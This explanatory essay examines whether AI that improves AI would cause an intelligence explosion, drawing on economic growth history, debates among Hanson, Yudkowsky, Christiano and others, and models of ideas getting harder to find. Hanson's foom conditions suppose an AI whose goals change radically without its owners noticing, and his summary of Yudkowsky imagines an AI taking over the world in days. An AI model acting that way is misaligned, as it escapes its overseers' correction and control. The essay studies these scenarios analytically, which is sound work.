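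A single curve does not fit all of the data. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulated histories. The curve also predicts faster growth since 1990 than the world has had. The surge of the 19th century looks like the start of a new growth mode, much as Hanson describes it. The recent slowness could be a pause in the acceleration or the end of it.

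### How far to trust the ancient data

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all rely on figures for people who left few records. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace these figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

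Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the industrial revolution. A single change around that time fits the data at least as well. He also suspected that Kremer had exaggerated how much early growth owed to innovation. He concluded that history gives less reason to expect another explosion than people might suppose.

Roodman had checked how much errors in the old figures would matter. When he raised or lowered the most ancient figures by a factor of almost three, and later ones by less, the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. This doesn't fully answer Garfinkel, because Roodman moved all the figures in the same direction at once, while the dispute is about whether growth in one ancient period was faster than in the one before.

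Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were very unreliable. If the population estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of only 1.5, the apparent speed-up over the next 1,500 years could vanish. But he thought the case for continuous acceleration was about as strong without these data. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better, and three separate modes fit that period badly. Separate modes also need more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit less impressive.

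Garfinkel also argued against a stronger claim than Roodman needs. In Kremer's simple theory, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. But growth still accelerates without limit if the rate rises more slowly than that, as it does in Roodman's fit.

Economists also disagree about modern growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern across countries and periods. If productivity rises from 100 to 102 to 104, its percentage growth falls, which fits neither a steady growth mode nor an accelerating curve. Total output can still accelerate if the number of workers and machines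 grows fast enough.

### If AI supplies the researchers

Kremer's loop between population and ideas stopped because a richer world no longer produced proportionally more people. AI could restore the link between output and ideas if extra output paid for more computers to run more AI researchers. Companies can add computers faster than families can raise children, and falling birth rates would not reduce the supply of AI researchers. Whether growth then accelerated would still depend on how much harder new ideas had become to find.

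If history is a single curve, restoring the link could make growth accelerate again from its present rate. Roodman's estimate implies that, without shocks, each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. People would see the acceleration in economic statistics decades before output first doubled within a single year, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. The actual pace could be much faster, because Roodman's estimate comes from a history in which researchers took some 20 years to grow up.

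On Hanson's account, a new growth mode would first show up in a small part of the economy. Christiano describes how a smooth process can look like a jump, because a fast-growing group barely affects world totals until it is large. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still. After six years it is only about 6 percent of the total, and four years later it is half. Hanson's 2008 article describes a transition with even less time to react. If the next transition resembled the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. But most fast-growing sectors slow down before they dominate, so rapid growth in AI would not by itself show that a new mode had begun.

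If the industrial revolution was a one-off, as Garfinkel suggests it may have been, there is no regular pattern to extend. AI could still cause a great acceleration, but the case for expecting one would have to rest mainly on how AI research works, not on the growth rates of ancient populations.

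## How the argument is made about today's AI

Hanson and Hall made their case before large language models existed. People still make the gradualist argument, but in different ways. Some think that using AI tools for AI research is no different from how engineers have always used their tools to build better ones. Others accept that automating AI research would be new but expect it to go slowly, because researchers will run short of computing power or data, or because the rest of society can't change as fast.

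### AI research as one job among many

Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, explained why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had talked about the idea so much. Around 2008, they wrote, most people either ignored advanced AI, thought it could not go far beyond human ability, or expected growth to carry on as usual. MIRI used recursive self-improvement to argue that a smart enough AI would far surpass people. Soares and Bensinger still thought the argument was right, but deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had led them to think that people might "fumble" their way to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it did much to improve itself.

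Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He wrote that improving AI is one of many things people do, so if AI catches up with people at most kinds of work at roughly the same time, it will catch up at AI research at about that time too. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he admitted he had made the range up.

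He also expected automation within AI research to be uneven. AI might write the code while people still chose the experiments, so the human parts of the job would limit the overall speedup. He thought this would make the acceleration continuous but still fairly rapid, over years instead of decades. He expected companies to share the improvements much as they share the results of human research today.

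Partial automation smooths the early part of this process more than the end. Suppose AI does part of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. People will see the final acceleration coming if AI developers take years to automate the last few percent of the work, but it could be abrupt if one new model can do all of that remaining work.

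Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a chain reaction, where the important threshold is the point at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Christiano thought AI would pass this point well before anything dramatic happened, so the speed of each round mattered more. In an invented example where each gain is 1.2 times the last, progress eventually becomes very fast, but if each round takes three years, people have decades to notice.

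Christiano also expected AI to make AI research slightly faster before making it radically faster. One commenter objected that language models often acquire particular abilities abruptly, even while their general ability to predict text improves smoothly, so a model might go straight from writing worthless research papers to writing very useful ones.

Soares conceded to Christiano that recursive self-improvement was not his main reason for doubting that AI would develop in Christiano's "normal, boring" way. He argued that natural selection had pushed human ancestors past a threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, after which a different, much faster process took over, and he expected AI to cross similar thresholds. Self-improvement could make the resulting jump bigger, he said, but it would be harder to start in a huge, opaque neural network than in a small, clean program, so it might not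 matter until after the most dangerous period. He added that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds.

This shifted the disagreement from feedback loops to whether abilities arrive in jumps. MIRI's favourite evidence was the board game Go. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human player, without redesigning themselves. Another commenter recalled Christiano's explanation that few people had been competing to build Go programs, and that competition makes jumps smaller. AI research is now extremely competitive, which supports Christiano's view, although a single discovery can still surprise all the competitors.

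Christiano expects progress to be continuous, but he thinks it could be very fast. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His reasoning still starts from ordinary research. As AI automates more of its own development, the amount and quality of research labour rise quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thought that Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing.

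### Karpathy and the 2 percent economy

Karpathy takes the historical claim much further. In the October 2025 interview, Patel asked whether a million copies of him working in parallel would lead to an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual", because people have been automating work for hundreds of years. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones on GDP growth and could not find it. He concluded that because new technologies spread slowly, their effects average out into the same growth curve. He expects the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2 percent a year.

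Patel objected that AI that can fully replace a worker is different from earlier inventions because it is labour itself, as if the planet had gained 10 billion people. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over much office work. Patel then pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, where plentiful talent, with little capital, produced decades of growth above 10 percent. These examples are imperfect because both cities were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, while AI would have to develop new technology.

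Patel's better example was the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2 to 2 percent a year without any single decisive invention. Karpathy, who had said that such a jump had no historical precedent, replied that he was suspicious of the early records. But even Garfinkel, who distrusts those records more than most, accepts that growth changed around then.

Karpathy also seems to have two growth trends in mind. At one point he agreed that AI would continue the accelerating trend of human history as a whole, which would mean an enormous acceleration in growth. Minutes later he said that growth would stay at 2 percent, which continues the trend of only the last two centuries or so.

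A steady growth rate doesn't show that computers had little effect, since growth might have slowed without them. Karpathy accepted Patel's suggestion that AI, like the internet, would help the economy stay on its 2 percent path. For that to happen, AI would have to be strong enough to offset whatever was slowing growth, but not much stronger. Karpathy expects this because he doubts anyone will suddenly have "a completely intelligent, fully flexible, fully general human in a box". He thinks AI will do some jobs, fail at others and spread gradually. The question was what would happen once AI could do everything a person can, and Mowshowitz complained in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this answer partly denies the premise. The complaint is fair, but Karpathy could reply that he disputes the premise.

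He has since become much more impressed by AI's abilities. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that in October 2025 he expected AI agents to need another decade before they really worked. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He changed his mind about software, but he could still hold that the wider economy will absorb AI as slowly as it absorbed computers.

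### Hanson after language models

Hanson's views have hardly changed. In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Foom Update*, he agreed that the new systems were impressive across a wide range of tasks and that their design seemed to matter a good deal. This was a small concession, since he had long argued that the choice between reasonable designs makes little difference. But he saw no sign of a local explosion, which he and Yudkowsky call "foom". He wrote that the new systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement and that the best was not much better than the second or third best.

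In a 2023 essay on which fears about AI are reasonable, Hanson put the probability of foom at much less than 1 percent. He argued that foom would require one AI system to find a way of improving itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked on many kinds of task, and kept working through enormous gains. The system would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing. Hanson thinks that big leaps in technology, broadly useful technologies, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that the combination is rarer still.

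In 2008 he already put the chance of a sudden rise by a single AI below 1 percent. The 2023 figure covers a longer list of conditions, so it doesn't necessarily mean he has become more confident. Some of the conditions also make the scenario easier to dismiss than it should be. For example, an AI whose owners gave it harmful goals from the start could be just as dangerous without any change in its values.

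Hanson's remark about self-improvement is now out of date, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. But Hanson never denied that AI would help improve AI. Christiano pointed out in the 2022 thread that Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines AI systems that double their own productivity within weeks, a few years after the first brain emulations. Hanson doubts that one small team would achieve such rapid gains alone.

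### A new loop with old brakes

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept more of the case for a new kind of loop than Karpathy does. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly its capabilities improve.

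Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether researchers could test drugs faster, for example by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. They do not treat the slow trials as a reason to stop worrying or hoping.

Slow institutions are a good reason to expect a delay between a new capability and its benefits, but a much weaker reason to expect slow AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as the model works, without a clinical trial or a change in the law. New medicines could take years to reach patients while AI companies develop several more generations of the models used to discover them.

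Kapoor and colleagues rely on a separate argument for the research loop. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks of the first kind. In their own project, CRUX, they give AI agents open-ended research to carry out. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

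This is useful evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up their work, because a company can benefit from an agent that runs experiments well even if the agent writes poor papers. Some important goals in AI research are also easy to check, such as training an equally good model with less compute.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the limit on acceleration lies within the research process itself. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he discussed the "software-only singularity", meaning self-sustaining acceleration that lasts for a long time with fixed compute and roughly fixed data. Developers might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His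 opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 percent.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which may be earlier than he once expected. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for US economic growth above 5 percent a year as about 2055 to 2060, but the two dates are not directly comparable, because growth could take off well after full automation, or before it. Patel reports that both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a serious plan in either case.

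### What would count against each view

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Erdil, like Kapoor and colleagues, mostly disputes the speed. Karpathy disputes that AI is a new direction at all. Hanson and Christiano also see AI research as continuous with ordinary research, but both allow for very fast growth.

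Different observations would therefore count against each view. Christiano proposed some tests in 2022, and Kapoor and colleagues are running theirs. The other tests follow from what each person has argued.

| Holder | Observation that would count against the view |
|---|---|
| Karpathy | Growth in the richest economies rises well above 2 percent and stays there |
| Christiano | AI makes AI research radically faster without first making it slightly faster, or doubles its pace while producing little of value elsewhere |
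| Hanson | One small project uses its own AI to pull far ahead of everyone else combined |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI agents regularly produce open-ended research that experts accept, or whole industries change soon after AI becomes capable enough |
| Erdil | AI progress speeds up many times over while compute and data stay roughly fixed |

For his second test, Christiano expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about $1 trillion. AI may be close to doubling that pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, with AI assistance responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR considered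 the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication.

If the estimate is right, it counts against Karpathy's description of AI-assisted research as "just so smooth", but not against his forecast for the economy. It counts little against Hanson's claim, which is about one project outpacing the rest of the world. It counts somewhat more against Erdil's argument, although a doubling is far short of a twentyfold speedup and Anthropic's compute was not fixed.

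Whether the software-only singularity happens within three years will also give some evidence about whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right, but it won't settle the question. Kokotajlo gives it at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil does, and Erdil gives it not happening in that time at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo does. Erdil also predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI could do both without anyone learning how strongly it speeds up its own development.

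## The reply that improving the improver is different

The farmers, scientists and toolmakers in the gradualists' examples improved what they worked with but kept the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky (2013) bases his reply on this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. People could use the gains from farming or science to get more food, more schools and better instruments, but not larger brains, faster neurons or a better way for those neurons to learn. An AI system could make the equivalent of all three changes by moving to more or faster computers and rewriting its own software. Yudkowsky therefore expects AI to progress much faster than any trend from human history would suggest, because the researchers behind those trends could not improve their own brains.

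In a 2008 comment reprinted in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. A wheelbarrow that starts one metre along a road and gains a metre a minute is 11 metres along after ten minutes. If its distance along the road instead doubles every minute, it is 1,024 metres along after the same time. Economies already have some feedback of this kind, since output pays for more tools and workers. Yudkowsky argued that AI would add feedback that changes the workers themselves.

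### Why a computer mouse is not recursive enough

In "Recursion, Magic", one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky sorts everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels.

| Level | What belongs there | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that designed the mind | Evolution, which produced the brain's wiring |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic machinery for thinking and learning | The brain's own algorithms, hidden from their owner |
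| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | The scientific method |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world | How much weight steel can support |
| Object | A particular problem | Building a bridge |

Yudkowsky calls this a causal tree, because a change near the root affects everything that grows from it. A better bridge helps the people who cross it, while a better understanding of steel improves every steel bridge. A better brain would improve science, and through it the understanding of steel and the bridges.

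Engelbart's mouse helped people work faster on particular problems, including some in computer design, but they still had to do most of the work of inventing the next tool themselves. Yudkowsky concluded, "A computer mouse isn't recursive enough." He asked readers to imagine a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. Such a mouse would have made Engelbart better at everything he did, including designing mice.

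Inventing a better learning algorithm is a specific problem, much like building a bridge. But if an AI solves it and then learns with the new algorithm, it has also improved its own basic machinery, which it can use on the next problem.

This is why Liu and colleagues' distinction between getting better at tasks and getting better at producing improvements is important. Suppose two laboratories each improve their products by 5 percent a year. One buys a tool that gives everything it makes a one-time 10 percent increase in quality. The other buys a tool that raises its yearly rate of improvement from 5 to 5.5 percent. The first laboratory stays ahead for about 20 years, then the second overtakes it and its lead keeps growing. Yudkowsky expects AI to go further than the second laboratory by repeatedly raising its own rate of improvement.

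AI companies can use the same model as an ordinary tool and to improve AI itself. When Claude fixes a company's billing software, it is a tool, like a computer mouse. If it finds a better way to train its successor, the successor may be better at finding the next improvement. The share of a company's code that AI writes includes both kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much of that work improves AI.

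Hanson replied that economists already pay close attention to which innovations raise growth rates and which do not. He thought Yudkowsky's case depended heavily on how Yudkowsky separated the two. An innovation's place in the tree is a poor guide to whether it raises growth rates. Farming sped up economic growth enormously, although it left people's brains much the same. Coffee acts directly on the brain and has had no comparable effect. An improvement near the root affects more things, but it can still be small.

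### A compiler that speeds itself up

Yudkowsky's own examples include programs that improve themselves, but only very slightly. One is an optimising compiler, which translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code. The result is a faster compiler that makes exactly the same translations, so running it on itself again changes nothing.

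The compiler can do a little better if it normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible speed-up. A faster version then gets through more of them before the deadline. Suppose the original compiler, with a speed of 1, finds enough to make a program 20 percent faster, and that a faster compiler finds proportionally more:

- first version: 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2
- second version: 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.24
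- third version: 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 1.248

Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so together they add up to 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.25. The compiler therefore never becomes more than 25 percent faster than the original, however often it recompiles itself. If the figure were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the compiler's speed would level off at ten times the original. Yudkowsky says the assumption of proportional gains is unrealistic, and a real compiler would probably do worse, because it would find the easiest speed-ups first.

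### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made a much more ambitious attempt in the 1980s with his program EURISKO. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for good solutions to problems such as designing computer chips. It also designed fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and became champion without ever having played against a person.

EURISKO had rules for inventing and changing rules, and it could apply these rules to themselves. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extreme. According to Lenat, most of the intellectual effort went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could change themselves and usually still work.

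In 2008 Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built. He considered it more recursive, in an important sense, than people or natural selection. But it stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements. Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules, but eventually even he could not get it any further.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options, and changed its rules either blindly or by following simple procedures. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of what went wrong, which had led him to move on to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Hanson found that theory quite plausible.

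If EURISKO lacked insight, a better design might have let it keep improving on its own. If it lacked knowledge, it needed what many other people had learned, which fits Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart's team fell short. One program from the 1980s can't settle which explanation is right, but it is good evidence that a system can rewrite the rules it uses to improve itself and still stop making progress.

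### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's example of a loop that explodes begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. When he first met the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he asked about a chart on which computing power kept growing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more basic than the engineers who produced it, because if engineers think faster, chips should improve faster.

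Suppose the chip designers are themselves programs running on the latest chips. Each doubling of chip speed takes them 18 months of work as they experience it, but they run faster as their chips improve.

| Doubling | Designers' speed | Calendar months needed | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

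The total approaches 36 months but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If the designers could move to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, speed would become infinite even sooner, after about 26 months. Chip speed *S* would grow at a rate proportional to *S*², because each percentage gain adds more speed when chips are faster, and faster chips let the designers make those gains more often. This gives *S* = 1/(1 − *kt*), where *t* is the time in months and *k* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 18.

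Yudkowsky does not believe these figures, because chips would run into physical limits, and he no longer expects Moore's law to matter much. He now expects an AI to improve its algorithms or use more existing computers, because waiting for a new chip factory would take too long. He still thinks the example shows that researchers who can speed themselves up should progress much faster than researchers who cannot. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

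The 36-month figure assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but Intel has had to put more research into each generation of chips. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the doublings would stay 18 months apart. Yudkowsky replies that Intel's investment has grown more slowly than the power of its chips. His colleague Carl Shulman observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If each doubling takes 50 percent more thought than the last, the intervals are 18 months, 13.5 months, about 10 months and so on. There is still an explosion, but the whole series takes 72 months instead of 36.

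The example also assumes that the designers do nothing but think. If building and testing take up 6 of the original 18 months and never get faster, the doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than 6. Progress therefore approaches three times its original speed but never exceeds it. Yudkowsky accepts that such limits exist. He says that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated about waiting for a telescope. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not what holds them back. This is reasonable evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but much weaker evidence about researchers who think a thousand times faster, because they would spend far more of their time waiting for equipment.

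### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treats all these cases as one question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking, or the computing power it obtains, to become a better thinker. The more this increases its ability to make further improvements, the higher the returns.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if about 0.6 percent of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay. The length of each round therefore matters as well as the size of the gains, as Christiano also argued. Yudkowsky expects short rounds because software can change quickly. But developers today usually have to train a new model, which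 takes much longer than editing a program.

The report describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes so much more work than the last that reinvesting it achieves almost nothing. Suppose an AI has to do ten times as much work for each extra unit of improvement. A thousand units of work then bring three units of improvement, and adding those three to the original thousand units of work raises total improvement only to 3.0013. An "intelligence combustion" resembles the growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", the gains are large and each round is short.

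Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion is human evolution. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Human brains are also only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. If more thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew. Natural selection produced these gains through random changes, so Yudkowsky expects an engineer that understands its own design to do much better.

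The fossil record is good evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs an enormous increase in hardware. It is less persuasive about self-improvement, because no early human redesigned a brain. At most, the fossils show how hard it was for better brains to evolve. Yudkowsky also accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could hide some of the increase in difficulty. He considers the objection that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they can talk and pass on what they know, a gain that may happen only once. He replies that people may have made only a small part of that gain, since AI systems could copy skills directly from one another. That is possible, but the fossil record cannot confirm it.

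Chess programs provide evidence on both sides. Giving the same program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, as someone who expected a fizzle would predict. Better algorithms have done far more. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. With a fifth of the computing power, it could expect to score about 95 percent of the points in a match against Deep Blue. But people wrote the better algorithms. Getting better at chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs, so this record can't show how strong the feedback would be if it did.

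Yudkowsky also uses chess to argue that better minds are worth more than additional ones. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people and won after four months. Yudkowsky later said this evidence was substantially weaker because Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game.

### What Yudkowsky left unformalised

Yudkowsky presented the report as an open problem. He wanted researchers to write each side's view as a set of curves relating investment to results, and to identify which curves were already inconsistent with history. They would then combine the rival views in one model and work out how likely each outcome was. He did none of this himself, and the report contains no estimate of the returns for any real AI system and no equation for how quickly improvements to AI become harder to find. He thought even a finished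 model would mostly give yes-or-no answers. He was confident that AI would "go FOOM", but said he could not give a precise rate.

He was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start an explosion. He guessed that it would have to be much more capable than an optimising compiler, but significantly less capable than a fast computer version of the mathematician John von Neumann. He admitted that this range mostly reflected ignorance.

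Yudkowsky predicted that any self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help or begin growing very rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range in between. Current AI does not fit neatly into either group. It cannot yet develop its successors alone, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it has already made its developers considerably faster. Yudkowsky was describing a mind that improves itself, and he left out the period when people and AI do the research together, during which the loop can strengthen gradually even if it eventually becomes explosive.

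### Hanson's demand for tested concepts

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument in a November 2008 post. In his summary, a machine can change more of itself than a person can, so it should improve faster. If its advantage is large enough, it could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky hurriedly corrected this, saying that progress would be flat below a certain threshold and explosive above it. Both versions are conditional, and neither establishes which side of the threshold a real AI would be on. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to assume that past growth rates will continue once the researchers change, but he does not show how large the new rate would be.

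Hanson doubts that anyone can work this out with concepts invented for the purpose. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collect, he argues that what counts as similar to a hammer depends on what someone wants to do with it. Weight and volume matter for carrying it in a toolkit, and colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall. To predict how machine minds will develop, Hanson relies on concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, which he says thousands of researchers have tested over decades. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he writes that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", and he thinks people should first try new ideas on familiar cases where they can check the results.

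Yudkowsky replied that people need some understanding of causes before they can choose the right concepts. For example, a long, thin pin has little weight or volume, but anyone who pictures putting it in a toolkit can see that it would be a nuisance to carry. Someone can also predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either because it has killed other people or because its poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. Only the second reason would help with a poison nobody has taken. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI is similarly unfamiliar, and he would compare its importance only with the beginning of life.

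In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from economics. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the higher inflation, and the relationship broke down. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the causes of such patterns, because a change in policy can alter the patterns. Yudkowsky thinks growth rates from the era of human researchers could stop holding in the same way. He adds that people who rely on past patterns can't agree on which ones to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the shifts to farming and industry, and one online commenter chose past predictions of a new world, none of which had come true.

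Hanson is right that Yudkowsky's main concepts are hard to test. Nobody has a unit for "insight", so if an AI stalls, one can always say it had too little. Yudkowsky is also right that a trend cannot show what will happen after its cause changes. A model could meet both objections by using measurable quantities and treating researchers as something that can itself improve. Economists had already built models of growth that feeds on itself. When Hanson and a commenter pointed Yudkowsky to some of them during the 2008 debate, he took back a challenge he had just made and started reading.

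## What economic growth theory says about self-improvement

According to economists who study growth, whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on whether better technology also increases the amount of research. Their equation for research can produce slowing, steady or accelerating progress. It can accommodate both Hanson's preference for tested concepts and Yudkowsky's objection about improving researchers, because the research effort in it can come from people or from software.

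### Ideas that build on ideas

In many growth models, long-run growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). In Paul Romer's 1990 model, that productivity is constant. If 1,000 researchers raise the level of technology by 2 percent this year, the same number will raise it by 2 percent every year after. Each 2 percent is a bigger step than the last, because researchers build on everything already discovered. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently raise growth to 4 percent a year.

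The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this does not fit the American record. Income per person had grown at a fairly stable rate since 1870, although research effort had increased enormously. In Jones's alternative, ideas still build on ideas, but they also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies Jones's equation to AI research. Without a constant that only sets the units, it is:

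dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for algorithmic efficiency.
- *dA/dt* is how fast that level is rising, for example the improvement per year.
- *R* is research effort.
- *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by only 52 percent.
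- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Economists call this "fishing out", because the easiest fish are the first to go.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is R^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 0 and λ is 1, this is Romer's model. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed research staff makes larger improvements every year, but each is a smaller percentage of what already exists. If β is above 1, the improvements also shrink in absolute size.

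### How fast ideas have become harder to find

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption on computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a 2017 draft with fuller figures, they calculated that the productivity of chip research fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Their estimates of the industry's overall decline in research productivity range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they count.

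The decline is even larger for the US economy as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Under Romer's assumption, growth would also have risen 23-fold. Each unit of research effort now contributes about one forty-first as much to growth as it did in the 1930s. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

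Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research on crops and diseases, and in most of the companies they studied. But research on cotton yields became more productive by one measure, and some cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity fell. Ideas in a young field may therefore get easier to find for a while, which matters for AI because the methods behind today's models are only a few years old.

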